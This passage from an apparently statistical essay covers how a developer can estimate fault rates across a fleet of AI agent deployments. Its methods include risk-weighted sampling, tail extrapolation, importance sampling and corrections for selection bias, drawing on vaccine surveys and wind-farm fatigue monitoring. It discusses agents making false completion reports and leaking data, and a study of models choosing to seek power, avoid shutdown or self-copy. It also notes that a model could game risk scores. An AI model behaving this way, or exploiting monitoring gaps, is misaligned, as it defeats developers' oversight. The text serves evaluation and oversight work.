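The developer can find more bad deployments by sampling more heavily where it expects them. Suppose 100 of the fleet's 10,000 deployments are bad, and the risk score flags 500 deployments, of which 80 are bad. A random sample of 200 would contain two bad deployments on average. If the developer instead takes 150 from the flagged group and 50 from the other 9,500, the expected number rises to about 24, nearly all from the flagged group.

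Weighting corrects for the unequal chances of selection by counting each sampled deployment as 500/150, or 3.3, deployments if it was flagged and as 9,500/50, or 190, if it was not. The 24 bad deployments found in the flagged group therefore represent 80. The larger group contains another 20, but a sample of 50 has a 90% chance of missing them all. The estimate is usually about 80, and finding one bad deployment in the larger group raises it to about 270. Its average over all possible samples is 100, the correct figure.

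This sample finds twelve times as many bad deployments as the plain random sample, but its estimate of the total is only slightly more precise, with a standard error of 63 deployments instead of 70. Neyman allocation would assign 59 places to the flagged group and 141 to the rest, which would reduce the standard error to 43 but find only about ten bad deployments. The better design depends on whether the developer needs examples to diagnose the fault or an estimate of how many deployments have it.

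The usual interval is also misleading here. When all 50 deployments sampled from the larger group are clean, the standard formula gives that group zero uncertainty, so the developer would report roughly 55 to 105 bad deployments in the fleet. But by the rule of three, those 50 clean results are compatible with as many as 570 bad deployments in the larger group alone. Reporting the two groups separately would show this uncertainty.

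Risk-based sampling is more persuasive when it finds nothing. If all 150 flagged deployments were clean, the developer could be 95% confident that no more than about eight of the 500 were bad. If it also knew that the flagged group contains 80% of all bad deployments, the limit for the whole fleet would be about ten, compared with 150 for a plain random sample. Nearly all of this gain comes from the 80% figure, which the developer can't check using a clean sample. Meletis and colleagues make the same point about animal disease, where negative results from a disease-free population provide almost no information about risk factors. The developer would have to take the 80% figure from past faults, and a new kind of leak might not follow the old pattern.

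### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting bad deployments doesn't show how likely the others were to misbehave. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request harmlessly thousands of times and harmfully once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

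Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define an input's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behavior. They use a small set of inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer inputs.

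The developer could run the same tempting test in copies of all 200 instrumented deployments. Suppose one deployment in 20 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the highest of the 200 is 0.001. The negative natural logarithm of the probability then falls from 9.2 at one in 20 to 6.9 at one in 200, a drop of a quarter for a tenfold increase in rarity. The fleet is 50 times the size of the sample, which is equivalent to 1.7 tenfold increases, so extending this trend lowers the figure to 4.2. The forecast for the worst of the fleet's 10,000 deployments is therefore about 1.4% per attempt, 14 times the highest probability in the sample.

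Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These misses were mostly on tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

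Their second experiment resembles a fleet more closely. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option under any prompt was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small sample had pushed the probability above one half, which are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. A multiple-choice answer may also differ from what an agent does with real tools.

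In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the points continue along a straight line far beyond the sample, which they would not do if, for example, the scores followed a bell curve. The second is that the sample includes the kinds of input that produce the highest scores in deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

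The second assumption has the same problem as the clean sample. If 20 of the 10,000 deployments share an unusual tool that makes leaks much more likely, a random 200 will include none of them about two times in three. The line then describes only the other deployments, however well it fits. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster can predict rare scores from common ones that carry little information about them. They propose retraining the model so that the tail of its scores follows the line. Retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where models guarded a secret password, and it made the worst leaks far less likely. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they caution that a model could learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

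Even the wording of a test request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They also accurately predicted the worst case among unseen requests, but they had split the reworded versions at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both the seen and unseen sets. This made the test easier than predicting the worst case among new kinds of requests.

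### Making the model misbehave on purpose

A developer can also search for rare transcripts. Optimized prompts and altered models will often produce the behavior, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure doesn't reveal how probable it is. To estimate that probability, the developer can use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves often and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model writes a particular harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the real one, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a case. Survey weights correct for oversampled deployments in the same way.

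Angell and colleagues made their altered models by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, in this case one that pushes it toward harmful answers. With 500 to 1,000 samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, called behavior posterior sampling. The goal is to draw transcripts that show a behavior, in the same proportions as the real model would produce them. To find the true proportions, they had a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 user prompts, a billion in all. They searched these answers for seven behaviors that a simple text rule can recognize, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, and used the results to build 21 tasks, in which the behavior's probability ranges from one in 100,000 to one in ten. A method passes a task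 if at least 10% of its answers show the behavior, and it scores better the more closely those answers resemble the real ones.

No method was faithful and also used little compute. Choosing among system prompts written by another model stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, and fine-tuning on real examples of the behavior overtook it only after about a million runs. Steering never passed on nine of the 21 tasks, which suggests that the reduction in compute Angell and colleagues found depends on the behavior. Steering worked for swearing and Chinese characters but failed for goblins at every level of rarity.

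The number of draws needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the method's examples and the real ones. On one swearing task with a true probability of about one in 18,000, fine-tuning reached a divergence of 3.1, so a few hundred draws would be enough. The best-ranked system prompt had a divergence of 25 and would need tens of billions of draws, far more than ordinary sampling. But building the fine-tuned version took 3.7 million model runs, about three quarters of them to search for real examples. Those search runs alone would contain about 150 real examples, enough to estimate the probability to within about 8% by simple counting.

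Xun and colleagues also used each method to estimate the behavior's probability from 960 draws. When 960 draws were enough for the degree of mismatch, the median error was about 7%. Otherwise most estimates were too low, often by a large factor, which is more dangerous in a safety assessment than estimating too high. The reason is the same as in the 50 clean deployments from the larger group. An altered model may rarely produce the forms of the behavior that are most typical of the real model, and each of these carries an enormous weight. Most samples contain none of them, so the estimate is usually too low even though it is correct on average.

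In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the real model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort toward unfinished answers whose activations suggest that the behavior is coming. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

These methods don't assume that the tail follows a straight line, but importance sampling needs an altered model that produces every form of the behavior often enough. The methods also don't predict which inputs the fleet will receive. The 21 benchmark tasks use fixed prompts, so each probability applies to one prompt. Xun and colleagues suggest adding a model that simulates users, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic those users are. For a fleet, the simulation would also have to include each customer's instructions,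 documents and tools. For example, if a leak starts with one clinic's misconfigured email tool, transcripts generated without that tool won't show it, no matter how many there are.

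## When the instrumented deployments differ from the rest

Selection bias is the error that arises when the instrumented deployments differ systematically from the rest. A random draw guards against it only if every deployment drawn ends up instrumented, but customers can refuse and contracts can forbid full logging. A developer may also skip the draw and instrument whichever deployments are easiest to reach. Suppose the 200 in the invented fleet are volunteers, mostly companies with capable engineers who welcome a free expert review. Their agents probably have better tools and clearer instructions than average, so the fault rate elsewhere could be higher than the 1.9% found among them. Adding more volunteers wouldn't reduce this bias.

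### How large the error can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is always the product of three factors:

sample average − fleet average = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the fleet in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the fault rate across the fleet. r is the correlation, across all 10,000 deployments, between a deployment's fault rate and an indicator that is 1 if the deployment is instrumented and 0 if not. The formula is exact algebra, so it holds however the developer chose the 200, as long as the reviewers recorded the fault rates correctly.

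When f is 2%, the square root is 7. If r is −0.05 and σ is 4 points, the sample average is 1.4 points too low. The experts would find 1.9% in a fleet whose true rate is 3.3%, and the true rate would fall well outside the ordinary 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.4%. A random sample of eight deployments would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 200 volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from eight randomly chosen deployments. In general, this effective sample size is f/(1 − f) × 1/r².

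A correlation of 0.05 is small by most standards, but it is about five times the 0.01 that a random draw from 10,000 deployments typically produces. Chance correlations are smaller in larger fleets, so the same r causes a larger error relative to the interval that the developer reports. With 20,000 volunteers in a fleet of a million, f would still be 2% and the error would still be 1.4 points, but the calculated interval would be ten times narrower. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong answer. The rule that fleet size hardly matters to the precision of an average applies only to random samples.

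The instrumented deployments can miss a rare fault entirely even when the correlation is smaller still. If 100 of the 10,000 deployments leak private data and none of those 100 is instrumented, the correlation r between being instrumented and leaking is only −0.014.

The developer can't calculate r from the 200 instrumented deployments alone, because the indicator is 1 for all of them. The calculation also requires the true fleet average, just as pollsters need the election result to measure the error in their polls. From 2016 US presidential election data, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. At that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

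### Vaccine surveys and their true answers

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the government's records of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group ran one through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per round, but it recruited people through a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets to some who lacked internet access. It was 4.2 points too high in May, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

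In April, the 250,000 weekly Facebook responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found worse results in India, where the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, making its roughly 25,000 weekly responses only as accurate as two random ones. A telephone survey with a proper sampling design and 2,700 responses a week still overestimated uptake by 14 points, and Yang and colleagues suspect that nonresponse was the cause. A developer who draws 200 deployments at random and then replaces each customer who refuses risks the same kind of bias.

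In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), the operators of the Facebook survey replied to an early version of the American study. They accept that the survey overestimated uptake but say it was meant to detect trends and compare places. It did much better at ranking the states by vaccination rate. In late March 2021, when the ranking was close to its worst, it would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately, and by summer it would have taken 15,000 to 20,000. They also point out that some respondents may misreport their vaccination status, an error that Meng's formula can't separate from selection.

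A sample of 200 volunteers could give a poor estimate of the fleet's fault rate but still correctly show that hospitals have a higher fault rate than law firms. The comparison works if the bias is about the same in both industries, which the developer can't check from the volunteers alone.

### A different mix of conditions

The simplest difference between the instrumented deployments and the rest is covariate shift. *Covariates* are a deployment's recorded conditions, such as its industry, tools, traffic and cheap score. Under covariate shift, the mix of conditions differs between the two groups, but deployments with the same conditions have the same distribution of fault rates in both.

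Suppose the only difference that matters is industry, with fault rates of 6% in the 1,000 hospitals and banks and 1.7% elsewhere, as before. Many hospitals and banks refuse instrumentation, so they make up only 10 of the 200 instrumented deployments, instead of the 20 that would match their share of the fleet. The plain average over the 200 is 1.9%, but the fleet's true rate is 2.1%.

Reweighting corrects this, just as it does for a random draw with unequal chances. Let π(x) be the chance that a deployment with conditions x is instrumented. The estimate is the weighted average

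Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/π(xᵢ),

where the sums run over the instrumented deployments and yᵢ is the fault rate that experts found in deployment i. Here π is 10/1,000 for hospitals and banks and 190/9,000 for the rest, so each hospital or bank counts as 100 deployments and each of the others as about 47. The weighted average is 2.1%, at the price of some precision. With the spreads used earlier (10 points among hospitals and banks, 2 points elsewhere), the standard error is 0.34 points, compared with 0.26 for a sample in the right proportions. Engineers reweight measurements from wind turbines by wind conditions in much the same way.

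In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) add the score to this estimate using a weighted difference estimator with a tuning factor. They prove that with the best factor, the score never makes the estimate less precise in large samples. They also give weights of (1 − π)/π for estimating the rate in the uninstrumented deployments alone, which here are 99 and about 46.

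The method relies on two assumptions about selection:

1. Among deployments with the same recorded conditions, whether a deployment is instrumented has nothing to do with its fault rate (conditional independence).
2. Deployments with any set of conditions found in the fleet have some chance of being instrumented, and that chance stays above a fixed minimum (overlap).

If the developer draws deployments at random with known probabilities, it can make both true by design. With volunteers, it also has to estimate π from the data. Zou and colleagues show that the method still works if the estimate comes from a correctly specified model of who gets selected. Counting is enough to estimate π for two industries, but a dozen conditions require a model, and the result then also depends on that model. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes the same problem under covariate shift, where prediction intervals lose their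 exact guarantee once the weights are estimated.

### Conditions that no instrumented deployment shares

Weighting fails without overlap. Suppose 500 deployments can make payments, and all of their customers have refused instrumentation. Their π is zero, so the weight 1/π is undefined. If the rate among the other 9,500 is 2.1%, the fleet's rate could be anywhere from 2.0%, if the payment agents never have the fault, to 7.0%, if they have it in every session. The developer could limit its conclusion to the 9,500, which is honest but leaves out the agents that handle money.

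The Indian Facebook survey had this problem on a huge scale. Only about 40% of Indian adults actively used Facebook, so the other 60% could not be selected. College-educated people made up 74% of the weighted sample but 13% of the adult population. The weights adjusted for age and gender but not education.

Having very few instrumented deployments of one type is nearly as bad as having none. If only one of the 500 payment deployments is instrumented, the estimate applies its rate to all 500. A reviewed rate of 20% in that deployment, instead of zero, would raise the estimate for the fleet by one percentage point.

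Recording more conditions makes conditional independence more believable but overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, so 200 instrumented deployments leave at least 824 of them empty. The developer would then use a model to fill the gaps, for example by assuming that a payment tool adds the same amount to the fault rate in every industry. That assumption may be reasonable, but the developer has no data from the empty combinations to check it.

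### Same conditions, different behavior

Conditional shift means that fault rates differ between instrumented deployments and the rest, even among deployments with the same recorded conditions. In the invented fleet, the volunteers might have staff who repair broken tools within hours. A volunteer's suspicious-looking sessions would then contain fewer real faults than those of another deployment with the same industry, tools and cheap score. Full logging may also cause conditional shift by changing how users or the model behave.

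The corrected estimate of 2.1%, with its interval of 1.8% to 2.4%, relied on a mean residual (reviewed rate minus score) of −0.9 points in the instrumented group. If the mean residual is only −0.1 points in the other 9,800 deployments, the fleet-wide mean is about −0.12 points. Adding this to the fleet's average score of 3.0% gives a true rate of about 2.9%, far above the interval.

Meng's formula also applies to residuals. Their standard deviation is 2 points, so an error of 0.8 points corresponds to a correlation of −0.056 between instrumentation and the residual. At that correlation, the score and the 200 reviewed deployments together give an estimate about as accurate as one from six or seven randomly chosen reviews.

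*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) splits the gap between two populations into covariate shift and conditional shift. The true rate is 1.9% among the volunteers and 2.9% elsewhere, a gap of 1.0 points. The average score is 2.8% among the volunteers and 3.0% elsewhere, so covariate shift accounts for 0.2 points of the gap. The other 0.8 points are conditional shift, which no reweighting by the score would remove.

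Jin and colleagues tested reweighting on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time. Some adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. This is fairly strong evidence that reweighting can fall short, since the laboratories followed the same procedures and measured outcomes in the same way.

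Weighting also left large errors in vaccine surveys. The Household Pulse survey weighted its responses by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 23 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with and without such weights. Weighting made 18 of them more accurate but cut the average error only from 11 to 9 points. Some of the remaining error may come from unvaccinated people who claimed to be vaccinated, rather than from conditional shift.

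Reweighting might work better for AI deployments when a fault comes mainly from the shared model weights, but the effects of a system prompt or a badly maintained tool are hard to capture in a few recorded conditions.

### Change over time

An instrumented group that represents the fleet well in March may represent it badly in June. In von Glasenapp's data for ages 18 to 59, seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated vaccination, and 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. The first vaccines went to people who are hard to survey, such as care home residents. Later, vaccinated people may have been more willing to respond than unvaccinated people. Correcting the autumn surveys for the error measured in spring would usually have made them less accurate.

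A model update can also change all 10,000 deployments on the same day, which can't happen in a human population. Suppose the new version writes more confident reports, so the score, which used to overstate the fault rate by 0.9 percentage points, now understates it by 0.5. If the average score after the update is 2.5%, the old correction gives 1.6%, but the true rate is 3.0%. Reviewing more sessions from before the update wouldn't help, because none of them used the new version.

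But the volunteers receive the update too, so new expert reviews would soon reveal the change. The developer could also update the 200 volunteers first and compare their sessions before and after. During that trial, they would be running a model no other deployment runs, so the developer could learn little about the rest of the fleet from their current fault rate.

A biased group can still be used to measure a change accurately if its bias stays constant, so the Facebook survey's designers advised users to focus on changes over time. Yang and colleagues found that estimates of change had larger effective sample sizes than estimates of the vaccination rate itself. But bias often grows with the thing being measured. If volunteers are always half as likely as the average customer to have the fault, a rise from 2% to 10% across the fleet would appear as a rise from 1% to 5% among the volunteers.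 The error would grow from one percentage point to five, even though the volunteers are the same companies throughout. Bradley and colleagues saw errors grow in all three American surveys between January and May.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The developer can bound the fleet's fault rate without assuming anything about the deployments it hasn't reviewed. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds for such problems around 1990. The method fills in the missing values with the lowest and then the highest possible numbers. If none of the other 9,800 deployments ever has the fault, the fleet's rate is 2% of 1.9%, or about 0.04%. If all of them have it in every session, the rate is about 98%.

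The bounds are 98 points wide because 98% of the fleet is unreviewed, and more careful reading by the experts would not narrow them. If half the fleet were instrumented, the bounds would still be 50 points wide. Nearly all the precision in an interval of 1.8% to 2.4% therefore comes from assumptions about how the developer chose the 200 deployments, or from a random draw that makes those assumptions true.

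Facts about how the fault occurs can narrow the bounds without any assumption about selection. Suppose a false completion report can happen only after a failed tool call, and error codes show failed calls in 6% of the other deployments' sessions. Then their fault rate can't exceed 6%, and the upper bound for the fleet falls from 98% to 5.9%. A developer could probably find several such limits in data it already collects, though each is only as reliable as the claim about how the fault occurs.

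### Between the extremes

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than testing whether it is true. Let d be the mean residual in the other 9,800 deployments minus the mean residual in the 200 instrumented ones. The estimate for the fleet is then 2.1% + 0.98 × d.

| Residual gap d, in points | Estimated fault rate | 95% interval for that gap |
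|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.4% |
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.3% to 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 2.9% | 2.6% to 3.2% |
| 2.0 | 4.1% | 3.8% to 4.3% |

If a regulator's limit is 3%, the estimate crosses it when d reaches about 0.9, and the upper end of the interval crosses it when d reaches about 0.6. The question is then whether volunteers could plausibly differ from other customers by that much.

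Evidence from elsewhere can help to show how the instrumented deployments differ from the rest. Meng suggests using correlations measured in one election as a starting point for the next. A developer could do the same if it had once audited an entire fleet, perhaps for a fault that was easy to check everywhere.

Jin and colleagues propose using the observed covariate shift to bound the unobserved conditional shift. To measure the covariate shift, they divide the difference between the two groups' averages on each recorded condition by that condition's standard deviation, then take the root mean square of the results. In the psychology projects, the conditional shift, measured in standard deviations of the residual, was usually smaller than this figure. Intervals based on this pattern contained the target result about as often as they should and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

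If the volunteers differed from the rest by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations on three conditions, the figure would be 0.41. With a residual standard deviation of 2 points, d would lie between about −0.8 and 0.8, and the fleet's rate would be between 1.3% and 2.9% before allowing for sampling error. That range just reaches the true rate in the example.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random disturbances make the sites differ. They limit the model to settings like these projects, where researchers try to keep conditions alike, and say it may fail if one study recruits university students and the next only middle-aged people. Companies that volunteer for expert review because their systems work well seem closer to that exception, so the pattern may not hold for them.

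### Choosing what to reweight by

Even when the developer has recorded the right conditions, it can make its estimate worse by adjusting for the wrong ones. Suppose the fault rate is 2% in both groups, so no correction is needed. Users complain only about real faults, but the volunteers' users report half of them while users elsewhere report them all. Complaints therefore occur in 1% of the volunteers' sessions and 2% of sessions elsewhere. If the developer reweights the volunteers' sessions to match the higher complaint rate, it estimates a fault rate of 3%. This estimate is too high because the adjustment treats a difference in how often users report faults as a difference in how often faults occur.

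The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed transportability theory to determine when such an adjustment is valid. An analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marks every point where the two populations may differ. The analyst then applies formal rules, which either give a formula for calculating the desired quantity in the second population from the available data or show that no such formula exists under that diagram.

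Suppose, for example, that the developer adds an instruction to all 10,000 deployments telling agents to check their work before reporting a task finished. Basic logs from every deployment record whether the check ran. Among the volunteers, it runs in 80% of sessions. Experts find the fault in 0.5% of the volunteers' sessions with a check and 4% of those without, for an overall rate of 1.2%. In the other deployments, slow tools often block the check, and it runs in only 40% of sessions. If the groups differ only in how often the check runs, the developer can weight the experts' two fault rates using the 40% from the logs, which gives an estimated rate of 2.6% for the other deployments.

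This calculation is valid only if nothing unrecorded affects both the check and the fault. If slow tools also cause faults directly, the diagram needs another arrow and the formula no longer holds. To use the theory, the developer has to state each of these assumptions, which is useful when experts disagree about them, but the theory doesn't provide a way to test whether the diagram is right. If the diagram marks the fault itself as differing between the groups for unrecorded reasons, the developer can't get the answer from the 200 deployments, however many transcripts experts read.

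### What the cheap scores can reveal

The automated scores cover all 10,000 deployments, so they can show some of these differences directly. An average score of 2.8% among the volunteers and 3.0% elsewhere is a sign of covariate shift. If 400 of the other deployments score above 15% and none of the volunteers do, overlap has failed for those 400. A sudden jump in scores after a model update shows that something changed, but it could be the agents' behavior or just a new writing style that makes the scores less accurate. Telling which requires expert reviews from after the update.

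The scores can't reveal conditional shift. In one version of the fleet, the score overstates the fault rate by 0.9 percentage points everywhere, and the true rate is 2.1%. In another, it overstates the fault rate by 0.9 points among the volunteers and 0.1 points elsewhere, and the true rate is 2.9%. Both versions can produce the same 10,000 scores and 200 expert reviews.

Only reviews outside the volunteer group can distinguish the versions. If experts reviewed 50 deployments drawn at random from the other 9,800, the mean residual would have a standard error of about 0.28 points. In the second version, that mean would be near −0.1, and the difference from the volunteers would be statistically significant about seven times in ten. Combined with the scores, those 50 reviews would put the fleet's rate at about 2.9%, with an interval of roughly 2.3% to 3.4%. That interval is wider than the volunteers'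 but centered near the true rate. Meng likewise recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests.

Some of the 50 customers would probably refuse too. If ten did, the worst-case bounds for deployments outside the volunteer group would be about 20 points wide, before allowing for sampling error, compared with 100 points when experts have reviewed none of those deployments.

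## Fatigue estimates for whole wind farms from a few instrumented turbines

Like AI developers, wind-farm operators have to infer the condition of a whole fleet from a few instrumented members, and researchers have checked the operators' solution against measurements. Wind and waves bend a turbine's tower back and forth millions of times, which slowly weakens the steel, a process engineers call fatigue. As a farm nears the end of its design lifetime, the operator has to decide which turbines can safely keep running. Strain gauges, which measure how much the steel stretches, provide the best evidence, but fitting them at sea takes experienced staff, careful surface preparation and suitable weather. Operators usually fit them to only about 10% of a farm's turbines, according to Noppe, Hübler and colleagues (2020), in *Validated extrapolation of measured damage within an offshore wind farm using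 instrumented fleet leaders*.

A fleet leader is a turbine fitted with gauges whose measurements the operator uses to estimate wear in the other turbines. Those others supply only routine control-system data, such as ten-minute averages of wind speed and power output. These data correspond to the error codes and scores that take little compute to produce in lightly observed AI deployments.

### From strain to a damage table

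The calculation starts with the fleet leader's strain record, cut into ten-minute intervals. For each interval, an algorithm called rainflow counting breaks the irregular signal into load cycles and sorts them by stress range, the difference between a cycle's peak and its trough. A joint can survive N cycles of stress range S, where N = a × S⁻ᵐ and the constants a and m depend on the material and the type of joint. With m = 3, a common choice for steel, doubling the stress range cuts N to an eighth.

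Miner's rule then adds up the damage:

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of cycles counted at stress range i, and Nᵢ is the number that would cause failure at that range. A joint that can survive a million cycles at a given stress range has used up a tenth of its life after 100,000 of them. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

Next, the analyst groups the ten-minute intervals by wind conditions and averages the damage in each group. This produces a damage table, which shows how fast the leader accumulates damage under each set of conditions. Noppe and colleagues used wind-speed bands that were mostly one meter per second wide. Some combinations of conditions never occur while the gauges are running, which leaves empty cells in the table. Noppe and colleagues filled each empty cell with the highest value among its neighbors, which is more likely to overestimate the damage than underestimate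 it.

The last step uses the target turbine's own weather record:

target's yearly damage = Σ dᵢ × pᵢ

where dᵢ is the damage the leader would accumulate in a year spent entirely in condition i, and pᵢ is the share of time the target spends in that condition.

Suppose there are only two conditions, calm and storm, and the leader would accumulate 1 unit of damage in a full year of calm and 10 in a full year of storm. It spends 10% of its time in storms, so its yearly damage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The target spends 20% of its time in storms, so the same rates give 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Copying the leader's total would underestimate the target's damage by about a third.

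This is the same reweighting that corrects for covariate shift between deployments, with weather in place of industry. It works only if a storm does equal damage to both turbines. If the target stands in deeper water and a year of storm would do 15 units of damage to it, its true damage is 3.8, and the estimate of 2.8 is about a quarter too low. The target's wind record wouldn't reveal the error, because it would be the same at either depth.

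### Tests from one turbine to another

Researchers can test the method on farms with several instrumented turbines by using one turbine's data to estimate the damage to another, then comparing the estimate with measurements from the second turbine's own gauges. Noppe and colleagues did this with three 2-megawatt turbines on similar foundations in one offshore farm. They used each turbine's data to estimate the damage to all three, which gave nine pairs, including three that paired a turbine with itself. With a table based on wind speed alone, the average estimate was within 3% of the measured damage in every pair.

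Noppe and colleagues then added turbulence, the amount by which the wind speed fluctuates, which should have improved the estimates. It made little difference for the two turbines in the middle of the farm, but when either was paired with the turbine at the farm's edge, the error rose above 20%. They suspect that the edge turbine's wind sensor read too low, so that the table attributed its damage to gentler winds than the real ones. The edge turbine also had less turbulent air, which does less damage, because for some wind directions no other turbine stood upwind. When the table used wind speed alone, these two effects roughly canceled out. Adding turbulence corrected for the second effect but not for the sensor error. The errors below 3% are therefore weaker evidence for the method than they first appear.

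Obdam, Rademakers and Braam (2009), in *Flight Leader Concept for Wind Farm Load Counting*, had earlier tried the method on a Dutch onshore farm of five turbines. They began by estimating power output, which causes no wear but which every turbine records, so they could check their estimates on all five. One turbine's estimate was badly wrong, and the most likely cause they found was again a faulty wind sensor. They concluded that calibrated wind sensors are "an absolute prerequisite" for the method.

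The developer of the invented fleet could run the same check. It could use the 200 instrumented deployments to estimate something it already knows for all 10,000, such as the number of failed tool calls, and compare the estimate with the true figure. A large error would show that the 200 are a poor guide to the fleet. A small error would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the same weights work for false completion reports.

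Rare events caused trouble in both projects. On an offshore farm of 36 turbines, Obdam and colleagues calculated that starts, stops and similar transitions contributed about as much load as normal running in undisturbed wind, though they had only a tenth as many records. On the onshore farm, most errors were below 5%, but estimates for emergency shutdowns were poor because the network was trained on only 16 ten-minute records of them. Noppe and colleagues excluded periods when a turbine produced no power, so their results apply only to normal operation. An AI fleet probably has equivalent events, such as tool outages or the first hours after a customer rewrites its instructions, and even a large collection of ordinary sessions might include few of them.

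The offshore test was also weaker than the onshore one. Obdam and colleagues trained their network on data from both instrumented turbines and then measured its errors on the same two machines. Most errors were below 5%, but this is little evidence of how accurate the network would be on the other 34 turbines.

### Adding a cheap sensor to every turbine

Later studies tried to improve the estimates with accelerometers, inexpensive motion sensors that an operator can put in every turbine. Santos, Noppe and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven farm-wide fatigue estimation on jacket-foundation OWTs for multiple SHM setups*, studied a farm of 48 turbines, two of which had strain gauges. They trained a neural network on the one at the farm's edge and tested it on the one in the middle. The average error, as a share of the highest load in the training data, was about 1% for the edge turbine in the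 same year, 1.7% for the edge turbine in a different year, and 2.9% for the middle turbine. The estimates for the middle turbine tended to be too low and were worst at medium wind speeds, where the wakes of other turbines made the air more turbulent than at the edge.

A comparison of eight sensor combinations showed that accuracy on the training turbine was a poor guide to which data would help on another turbine. Adding a low-quality accelerometer to the control-system data did little for the training turbine but cut the error on the other turbine by almost two percentage points. Adding an estimate of the wind's thrust on the rotor improved accuracy on the training turbine but slightly reduced it on the other. An analyst who looked only at the training turbine would have kept the thrust estimate and dropped the accelerometer. A developer selecting features for its easily computed score could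 make the same mistake unless it tests them on deployments it left out of the training data.

The model with 2.9% error also needed high-quality accelerometers, which only the two instrumented turbines had. With the sensors available on the other 46, the error on a new turbine was around 4%. Santos and colleagues ran two such models across the whole farm, and the models' load estimates differed by 6% on average.

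*Farm-wide interface fatigue loads estimation* (2024) describes a farm with reliable accelerometers in every turbine and three fleet leaders. Over nine months, the accumulated error for each month stayed below 5%. Errors were larger under high loads, which the study attributes to the use of ten-minute statistics. The study favors training on data pooled from several turbines over relying on a single leader. Its model is deliberately biased toward overestimating fatigue. This is sensible when an underestimate could keep an unsafe turbine in service, but it also biases the farm's total upward.

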